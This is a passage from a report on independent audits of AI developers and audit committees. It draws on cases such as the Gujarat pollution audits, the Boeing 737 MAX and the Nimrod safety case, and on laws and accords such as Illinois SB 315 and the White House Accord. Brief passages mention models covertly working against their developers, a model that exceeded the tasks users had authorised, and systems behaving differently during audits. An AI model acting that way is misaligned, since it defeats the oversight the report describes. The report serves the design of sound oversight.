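Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions, excluding the most polluting class, which engineering colleges and similar institutions audited. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones, according to the research centre J-PAL. The new rules had four parts:

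- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, which J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* puts at 45,000 rupees per audit. It was enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
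- At the start of the second year, the researchers told auditors that their pay would now depend partly on how closely their readings agreed with the re-checks.

Late in the second year, the same colleges made unannounced re-checks at a random sample of the plants that were under the old rules. About six months after the last audit, the researchers surveyed pollution at all the plants.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low ones. Across all pollutants, auditors understated readings by an average of 0.30 standard deviations.

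Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied, a fall of 23 percentage points. Relative to the re-checks, the readings they reported were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than under the old rules, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap between reported and re-checked readings. The result held when comparing reports by the same auditor for those who worked under both sets of rules at once. The new rules therefore made the same auditors report more truthfully, rather than only attracting more honest firms.

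Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new rules, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. The board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants faced the worst consequences if auditors reported honestly.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that the second year's accuracy payments helped independently of the other changes. They also warned that their results might not apply in other sectors or countries. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the board, which was persuaded, went on to assign auditors at random and pay them a fee set in advance.

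### What carries over to AI audits

An AI audit firm that a developer can replace next year faces the same commercial pressure as the Gujarat auditors did. The old rules in Gujarat required certification and rotation every three years, and auditors could lose their licences, but this did not prevent false reports. Laws on AI audits tend to rely on similar safeguards, which may also prove inadequate.

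The new rules would suit a narrow product quite well. For the hypothetical X-ray tool, a public body could assign the audit firm, pay it a fixed fee and send a random fifth of the test images to a second group of radiologists. If the firm had counted missed cases as correct results, or dropped difficult images without disclosing it, the second reading would probably reveal it. The maker would have to keep the exact version the firm tested, since an update could change the results.

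The method is harder to apply to frontier models. A second team can check a factory's reported emissions by measuring them again with the same instrument. But an auditor who concludes that a model's safeguards would probably stop someone from building a weapon is making a prediction, which cannot be checked if nobody tries. A second team can repeat the tests, but it may overlook the same methods of attack. Accuracy payments would therefore work for measurements, such as a detection rate, but much less well for judgements about rare disasters.

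Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of auditors. A draw among two or three qualified firms offers little protection, particularly if they all hope to win other work from the same few developers. Each re-check also exposes an unreleased model to another group of people, which makes secrecy harder to maintain.

The fall in pollution may be the least transferable result. The regulator in Gujarat could close plants and, according to Duflo and colleagues, penalised violations surprisingly often when it had evidence. More truthful auditors might not change the behaviour of a developer that faced no such regulator.

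### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Gujarat auditors worked for separate firms, but in American aviation, many of the people who check a new aircraft for the government work for its manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. For decades it appointed individual employees of manufacturers to make some of the checks, and they dealt with the agency directly. From 2009 Boeing ran this work through an internal unit under the Organization Designation Authorization programme. Boeing selected, paid and managed the unit's engineers, although they acted on the FAA's behalf.

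One of the aircraft they assessed was the 737 MAX, which had a new flight-control function called MCAS. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

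The FAA had approved the aircraft without fully understanding MCAS. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail at each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The group did not know that MCAS could operate at low speeds and left it out of its report, and it was then missing from airline manuals and training materials too. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

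A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Several engineers with delegated authority knew of the test but did not tell the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated staff who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

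Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves the individual members of a manufacturer's unit, and company managers who interfere with them can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The Act also limits delegation of the most critical design features until the FAA has reviewed them. It kept delegation, presumably because the manufacturers still had the expertise. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

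Boeing's delegated engineers would have failed most of the checks in the table above, starting with employment. But an outside auditor might also have missed the danger if Boeing had shown it only the original description of MCAS. An audit contract should therefore require the auditee to report every significant change made after the auditors receive their documents. In the X-ray example, the maker might raise the score at which the tool flags an image a week after the auditors measured its detection rate, in order to reduce false alarms.

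### The Illinois audit clause

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, turns some of these principles into law. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The wording of the audit clause did not change after the engrossed bill, an earlier official version of the act.

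The duty applies to large frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, such a developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to write, follow and publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new model.

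Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. But to protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who cannot take notes may struggle to support a critical finding later.

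The report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority;
- the names of the people involved in the audit, their conflicts of interest, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts;
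- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. State officials are entitled only to a redacted version, even on request. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, although the audit clause never requires a developer to give them one.

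A developer that fails to commission the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

Of the six parts of independence, the clause is strongest on direct financial ties, but it does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It does not stop a firm from auditing a framework it helped to write, or an auditor from leaving for a job with the developer, though the report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the team. The developer chooses the auditor each year, and the Act sets no limit on reappointment. A ban on result-based pay cannot remove the auditor's hope of being hired again, the incentive that corrupted the old system in Gujarat.

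Illinois could fairly easily move towards a pooled fund. The Act already charges each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering it, and legislators could extend that charge to pay for auditors whom the state assigns. The state could then also reward auditors for accuracy, as the Gujarat researchers did.

### TechNet's objection

The trade group TechNet opposed the bill's audit requirement. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a legislative committee in May 2026 that Illinois would make private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails, WTOP reported. OpenAI and Anthropic, which expect to be audited, supported the bill.

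Under the Act, the auditor checks whether the developer met its statutory duties and followed its own framework, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. If the framework requires a particular test before every release, the auditor needs little personal judgement to check that the results exist and are dated before the release.

Other parts of the clause require more of an auditor, who must decide whether a deviation is "material", whether compliance was "substantial", and whether senior staff have real authority. Accountants make similar judgements, but they have long-established standards and past cases to guide them. TechNet is right that "generally accepted" standards for auditing a frontier developer barely exist, and that two competent firms could therefore reach different conclusions about the same company. This seems a better argument for writing standards before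 2028 than for having no audits, especially since the Act requires auditors to explain their methods, which would let others see why two firms disagreed.

Narrowing the question also makes the audit less useful. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, pointed out that a developer could do everything its framework promised and still release a risky product. A developer that makes vague promises would pass an audit more easily than one that commits to specific tests.

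### Does New York's RAISE Act require an audit?

Published accounts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act differ on whether it requires an independent audit and how often. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among the law's requirements. WTOP's report on Illinois mentions only a single audit in New York, due when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. Levi and colleagues write that only Illinois requires an audit.

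The statute supports Levi and colleagues, since the New York State Senate text that the governor signed in December 2025 contains no audit duty. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Illinois later used much of the same wording. New York legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports that the requirement was dropped. The mistaken accounts may be based on the bill as introduced.

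An amendment then replaced the whole article before it took effect. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it applies from January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state to what extent outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model. Neither duty obliges them to hire an auditor, and a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluator took part.

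The dropped clause would not have banned financial interests or result-based pay, both of which Illinois bans. But it would have let New York's attorney general read the unredacted report on request, and Illinois has no such provision.

Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill in May 2026 to add annual verification by an outside firm. In his memorandum, reproduced by Smith Moses, he writes that no mechanism exists to check whether companies follow their safety plans. The firm would check whether the developer followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the firm's findings. The firm would publish its own summary within 60 days of finishing its report, and state officials could inspect the full version.

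Under the bill, developers could choose any firm without a financial stake until 2029, when they would have to use one accredited by the state. The state could also bar a firm's employees from working for a frontier developer for a period after they leave the firm, a restriction Illinois does not impose. The bill was still in committee when Smith Moses described it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced a bill in Congress that would require independent audits of large frontier developers nationwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Illinois Act already lets developers comply with a designated federal law instead of the Act, but only if that law requires third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those the Act requires.

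## The auditing committee and its work

The auditing committee decides which audit findings matter most and makes the auditee's managers act on them. Managers under pressure to sell a product may otherwise put this off. The committee also makes several decisions before the audit begins, because choosing the wrong firm or not showing the auditors the part of the system that is failing can be enough to make a report weak.

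### What the committee decides and what it leaves to the auditors

| Stage | Auditing committee | Audit team |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | Approves the audit firm, its fee and the scope, after checking the firm's independence | Proposes a plan and lists the access it needs |
| During the audit | Meets the auditors without managers present, and settles disputes over access | Chooses and runs the tests, interviews staff, and records anything the auditee refuses |
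| Report | Receives the full, unedited text | Decides the findings and signs the audit opinion |
| Afterwards | Sets deadlines for repairs, and decides whether to escalate or halt use | Tests the repairs |

This division keeps either group from judging its own decisions. Committee members who picked the test images could hardly be neutral about a complaint that the images were too easy, and auditors who designed the repairs would be examining their own design the following year.

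Suppose the auditors of the invented X-ray tool find that it flags 94% of collapsed lungs on images from fixed scanners but only 81% on images from bedside scanners. They report both figures, and the committee decides what to do. It could stop the tool's use on bedside images only, on condition that radiologists read all of those within a set time, and give the maker 60 days to correct the fault. This may be better than having hospitals switch the tool off altogether, which would also send the images it flags correctly back to the ordinary queue and make some of those patients wait longer. If the maker misses the deadline, the committee can escalate to the maker's full board, then to the hospitals, and finally to the device regulator. The committee should agree on these steps in advance, because members who have to work them out during a dispute will be tempted to grant another extension.

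The private meeting matters because auditors may hesitate to complain about a manager who is in the room. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's outside assessors, for example, can talk freely only with staff the company has approved in advance and cannot read its internal messaging system. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that one of them, Apollo Research, may not publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. A committee of OpenAI's own directors could ask Apollo in private what it had heard, since the information would stay inside the company, and could then press managers to confirm it or explain why they would not.

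### Audit committees in company finance

Companies have much longer experience with committees that oversee the audit of their accounts. Many American companies had such committees before 2002, but members could have other ties to the company. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its audit committee had accounting expertise, as its chairman was a former accounting professor. But Enron was also paying another member, the British politician Lord Wakeham, $6,000 a month as a consultant, according to a US Senate subcommittee's 2002 report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*.

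The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the US Securities and Exchange Commission to keep companies off the stock exchanges unless their audit committees met certain rules:

- Every member must be a director who takes no consulting or advisory fee from the company and is not otherwise affiliated with it. Members may still receive their fees as directors.
- The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The auditor reports directly to the committee, which also resolves disagreements between the auditor and managers.
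- Employees must have a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about the accounts with the committee.
- The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense.

A company must also disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if there is none, explain why. The anonymous channel might have helped the Morton Thiokol engineers who objected to the Challenger launch.

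Research supports some of these rules better than others. In *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (2002), Klein studied large American companies in the early 1990s and found more signs of manipulated profits where the committee was less independent. The effect was strongest where outside directors were in the minority, so her results are weaker evidence on whether every member needs to be independent. In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (2004), Abbott, Parker and Peters compared 88 companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not. Corrections were less common where the committee was independent, met often and had a financial expert.

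*Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) examines dismissals of auditors who had just warned that a client might go out of business. Clients were less likely to dismiss these auditors if the audit committee was more independent and its members held less of the company's stock. Sarbanes-Oxley allows committee members to own shares. This may be a weakness to avoid in AI companies, where a successful release can greatly increase the value of a director's shares.

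All three studies compared companies that had largely chosen their own arrangements, so good management may explain both the better committees and the better accounts. Comparing the years before and after the Act does not isolate the committees' effect either, because the Act also introduced inspections of audit firms and made executives certify their accounts. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) reviewed the earlier research and concluded that it did not justify requiring fully independent committees.

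A committee may also have less control in practice than in law. For *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors, who described committees as much more active and knowledgeable than before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the auditors still saw managers as a driving force in hiring and dismissing auditors, although the Act had given that decision to the committee.

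Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The committee that oversees the audit of its accounts must consist entirely of independent directors within a year of listing. No comparable American rule covers the board committee that oversees the safety of its models.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI in some reports) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. It resembles the arrangements in company finance. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

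1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
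4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The committee would thus hear about the same controls from three groups, which helps only if managers cannot influence all three. In August 2026 Google was preparing to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from its research lab, DeepMind, into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared this would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). A board committee that depended on such a team would need to meet the team's members without their managers.

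The accord originally contained no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
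| December 31, 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 (an aim only) | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The order of these dates allows a company to hire its auditor a month before the committee meets, in which case managers will probably choose the firm and agree on its terms. The auditor may also start before the company has adopted minimum standards for the controls it is supposed to test. The commitment about the committee is the weakest of the five, since the White House statement quoted by CNA says only that the companies "will aim" for it to meet.

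Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it carries no legal weight. It creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. According to National Law Review, it also sets no testing methods, does not establish who qualifies as an independent auditor, and does not require companies to publish the results. It does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The December dates leave these questions open. As Stan points out, they also include no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet every deadline without receiving an audit report.

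Even so, the accord was a considerable change for the administration. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted the leading evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". The text also says that turning the four layers into law may make sense later.

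### Auditors and committee members named so far

OpenAI and Anthropic had named outside reviewers by early December. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitments under the accord. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's, since it will help debug models during training and its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers.

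According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors. SecureBio has the narrower task of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

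It is debatable whether these arrangements amount to the external audit that the accord describes, though thezvi thinks it plausible that OpenAI's do. Most of the reviewers examine particular claims or risks, whereas an auditor under the accord should assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work. A committee could find any control that nobody is checking by listing each one beside the reviewer responsible for it.

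OpenAI and Anthropic also have board committees that could take on the duties in the accord. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined it in September 2026. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX appear not to have announced an auditor or committee members for the accord.

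### Board committees and outside panels

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest thing to an outside expert panel at a frontier developer. According to Anthropic (2026), its trustees hold no equity and are independent of the company's managers and investors. Unusually, the Trust also has power over the board.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
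|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Includes specialists in machine learning and AI safety | Includes a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist |
| Access | Senior managers brief it on the safety evaluations of major models | Advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks |
| Loyalty | Members are directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it | Trustees have no financial stake, but the founders helped to select the first ones |
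| Power to stop a release | Can halt one directly | Can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, but not dismiss the chief executive |

OpenAI's committee has become more independent since its creation in May 2024. It began with three outside directors and six employees, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024). Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions. Within four months, OpenAI had rebuilt it as an independent committee under Kolter, with the power to delay releases together with the full board, as reported in The Decoder's *New oversight committee gains power to delay OpenAI releases over safety concerns*.

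An agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 gave the committee explicit authority to halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the chief executive or a substitute makes the ordinary release decision, so the committee has to step in to stop a release. Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, but Kolter does not, and Christiano attends only as a non-voting observer.

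Christiano seems unlikely to approve things out of politeness, given that he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thought that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. Outsiders would find it difficult to judge the committee this way. For example, OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it did not reliably stay within the tasks users had authorised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee demanded it, approved it or was only told about it.

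The Trust has less direct influence on a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it acts through the directors it elects, who could replace the chief executive. That might change the company's conduct over several years, but it would probably be too slow to stop a model due out next week. The Trust can also offer advice before a decision, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's share prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

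Most outside panels have no power over who sits on a company's board of directors. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed the advice of its AI ethics board in 2019 and kept face recognition off its cameras. In 2022 the ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers, and within weeks Axon announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine members of the ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project amid criticism.

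A developer could combine the two forms by letting a board committee keep the power to stop a release and adding outside experts who read the full audit report and may publish a dissent. Directors would have a harder time overlooking a finding if they knew that someone outside the company had read it too.

### The Nimrod safety case

A committee can have enough power and a paid independent adviser and still approve work that nobody has checked. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the British government appointed to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and ignited on a very hot pipe. This hazard had been present in the aircraft's design for decades.

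The Nimrod's safety case should have identified it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work in the early 2000s for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft. As the independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ should have checked that BAE Systems had assessed the risks properly and supported its conclusions with evidence.

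BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at the 2004 handover meetings the company gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. QinetiQ had not read the reports. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no searching questions, and later supported approving the work. The Ministry's team accepted the work and afterwards rated the fire hazard as tolerable.

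According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Having an independent adviser may have made things worse, since the Ministry's team could take QinetiQ's support as a sign that someone had checked the details. If anyone at the meeting had asked how many hazards were still open and insisted on seeing the list, the team would have had good reason to refuse the work.

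### Signs of a committee that only ratifies

These cases suggest several warning signs:

- Members receive a long report the day before the meeting, or cannot answer simple questions about it.
- The minutes record that an independent adviser attended or agreed, but not what the adviser read or tested.
- The committee approves the work without asking for a list of unfinished items, or approves it with unfinished items that have no deadline and no person responsible.
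- Managers propose a single audit firm and stay in the room whenever the committee speaks to it.
- A deadline for a repair passes, and the committee extends it without asking what risk users face in the meantime.
- The committee has never rejected, delayed or changed anything.

None of these is conclusive. A committee might never reject anything because managers expect difficult questions and correct faults before each meeting. An outsider could check this by comparing the drafts managers first sent to the committee with the versions it approved. If they are always identical, the committee probably has little effect.

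### A first agenda for the X-ray tool's committee

The committee for the invented X-ray tool consists of two radiologists, a statistician and a patients' representative. Because it is an outside panel, the maker and the hospitals must first give it some power by contract. The members meet before the audit begins and receive the papers ten days in advance.

| Agenda item | Papers | Minutes that would show the committee did its work |
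|---|---|---|
| 1. Conflicts of interest | Signed declarations | Dr A said that her hospital was considering buying the tool. She will not vote on the choice of auditor. |
| 2. Powers | Draft contract | The draft let the committee only recommend a suspension. Members refused to sign it. The maker agreed that hospitals must stop using the tool within 24 hours of a notice from the committee. |
| 3. Choice of auditor | Bids from three firms, with their earlier work for the maker | The committee rejected the maker's preferred firm, which had advised the maker on its test method. It appointed another by two votes to one. The statistician dissented because the firm had little experience with bedside images. |
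| 4. Scope | Draft audit plan | The maker asked to leave out bedside images because many are of poor quality. The committee refused, since the maker sells the tool for use on them. |
| 5. Known failures | List of missed cases and complaints | The maker knew of 14 missed cases and had investigated nine. Its head of quality must report on the other five by April 30. |
| 6. Grounds for halting use | Proposed limits | If the auditors estimate that the tool detects fewer than 85% of collapsed lungs on either type of scanner, the chair will suspend its use on those images without waiting for a meeting. For 85% to 90%, the committee will meet within a week. |
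| 7. Private session with the auditors | None | The maker's staff left at 3.10 pm. The auditors said they had not received complaints from two hospitals. The chair will obtain them by Friday. |

An entry such as "the committee noted the list of missed cases" would be much less informative, because members could have noted the list without opening it. The minutes of the second meeting should also record what was done about the committee's demands from the first. For example, they might record that the head of quality reported on four of the five remaining cases and asked to close the fifth because the hospital had deleted the image. They might then record that the committee refused to close it until the auditors had asked the hospital for a backup copy.

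## Setting the scope and getting access

The scope of an audit is what the auditors agree to examine, and their access is how much of that the auditee lets them see. The auditing committee should settle both together before the audit begins. Auditors who promise an opinion on a whole company but can only type questions into its chatbot will have to rely on the company's own claims for most of what they report.

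### Model, deployed system or organisation

An audit can cover a model, the deployed system around it, or the organisation that runs both. In the invented X-ray example, the model scores each image. The deployed system adds the threshold above which the tool flags an image, the software that fetches images from the scanners, and the reading list on the radiologist's screen. The organisation is the tool's maker, including the engineers who change the threshold and the staff who handle complaints.

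An auditor who tested only the model could truthfully report that it gives 94% of collapsed lungs a score above the threshold. Patients would get no benefit if a software fault sent the flags to a list that nobody opens. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part that does not represent it. They describe four ways it can happen at a frontier developer:

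- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditors examine the best-known product and miss a riskier one. Developers also run research models, early versions for partners, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.
- **Configuration drift.** The model stays the same, but someone relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or changes which requests go to which model. The audit result then describes a system that no longer exists.
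- **Unsafe combinations of safe parts.** A model may refuse harmful requests in a chat window but still contribute to harm when other software lets it carry out a long series of actions.
- **Mismatched security.** The public product is well protected, but the servers that store the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors tested.

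Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the main unit of the audit and combine evidence about its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware records could reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned to the auditors. Knowing who wrote a document, and under what pressure, helps auditors decide how far to trust it.

A whole-company audit takes longer and costs more, and auditors with a fixed budget must examine each part less closely. The better choice depends on who will rely on the result. A hospital deciding whether to keep the X-ray tool mainly needs an opinion on the deployed system and the parts of the maker's organisation that can change it. A government worried about the theft of a frontier model needs an opinion on the company, since auditors can learn almost nothing about who can copy the weights by testing the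 public chatbot.

The scope should also name the risks. For frontier companies, Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, because these are harder to trace to one company's conduct.

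### What auditors examine in a deployed system

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that faults in a deployed system can come from data collection, other software, or how the parts fit together, as well as from the model itself. The table lists what auditors would ask for, with examples from the hypothetical X-ray tool.

| Item | What auditors can learn from it |
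|---|---|
| Intended use | Whether hospitals use the tool on patients it was not designed for, such as children |
| Hazard analysis (the maker's list of ways the tool could cause harm, with a safeguard for each) | Which hazards the maker overlooked, and which safeguards exist only on paper |
| Data pipeline (the steps that carry an image from the scanner to the model) | Whether images arrive late, cropped or not at all |
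| Model version | Whether hospitals run the version that the maker tested |
| Surrounding software | Whether a correct flag reaches the reading list |
| User interface | Whether staff can tell "nothing found" from "image not analysed" |
| Training of users | Whether night staff know that an unflagged image may still be urgent |
| Logs | When the tool was offline, and how long flagged images waited |
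| Incident records | Whether the same fault occurred at several hospitals, and whether the maker closed complaints without investigating |
| Change control (the procedure for approving changes) | Whether engineers released a change without testing it again |
| Decision records | Who accepted a known risk, and what they knew at the time |

Auditors learn most by comparing these items with one another. For example, the maker's change-control procedure might require a new test whenever an engineer changes the threshold. If the logs record a new threshold in March and the auditors can find no test from that month, the procedure has failed, which they could not have learned from reading the procedure alone.

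The interface and user training are harder to assess than the rest. Vadlamani and colleagues note that no good benchmarks exist for how people understand and trust a system's recommendations. An auditor may have to sit in the reading room for a few nights and watch whether radiologists ever open an unflagged image early.

Auditors should get the system from a customer when they can, rather than accept a copy from the maker. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests than on the road, and an AI company could similarly make a model behave differently during an audit. An honest company might send the wrong version by mistake.

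### A scope statement for the X-ray tool

For the invented tool, the committee might approve this statement:

> The audit covers version 3.2 of the tool, with the threshold in use on March 1, as installed at four named hospitals. It includes the model, the software that receives images and orders the reading list, the screens that staff see, and the instructions and training they receive. The auditors will test the tool on frontal chest X-rays of adults, taken on fixed and bedside scanners between January and June. They will also examine the maker's hazard analysis, complaints, change records and release decisions since version 3.0, and the tool's logs at the four hospitals. They will not assess the treatment patients received after diagnosis, or the maker's other products.

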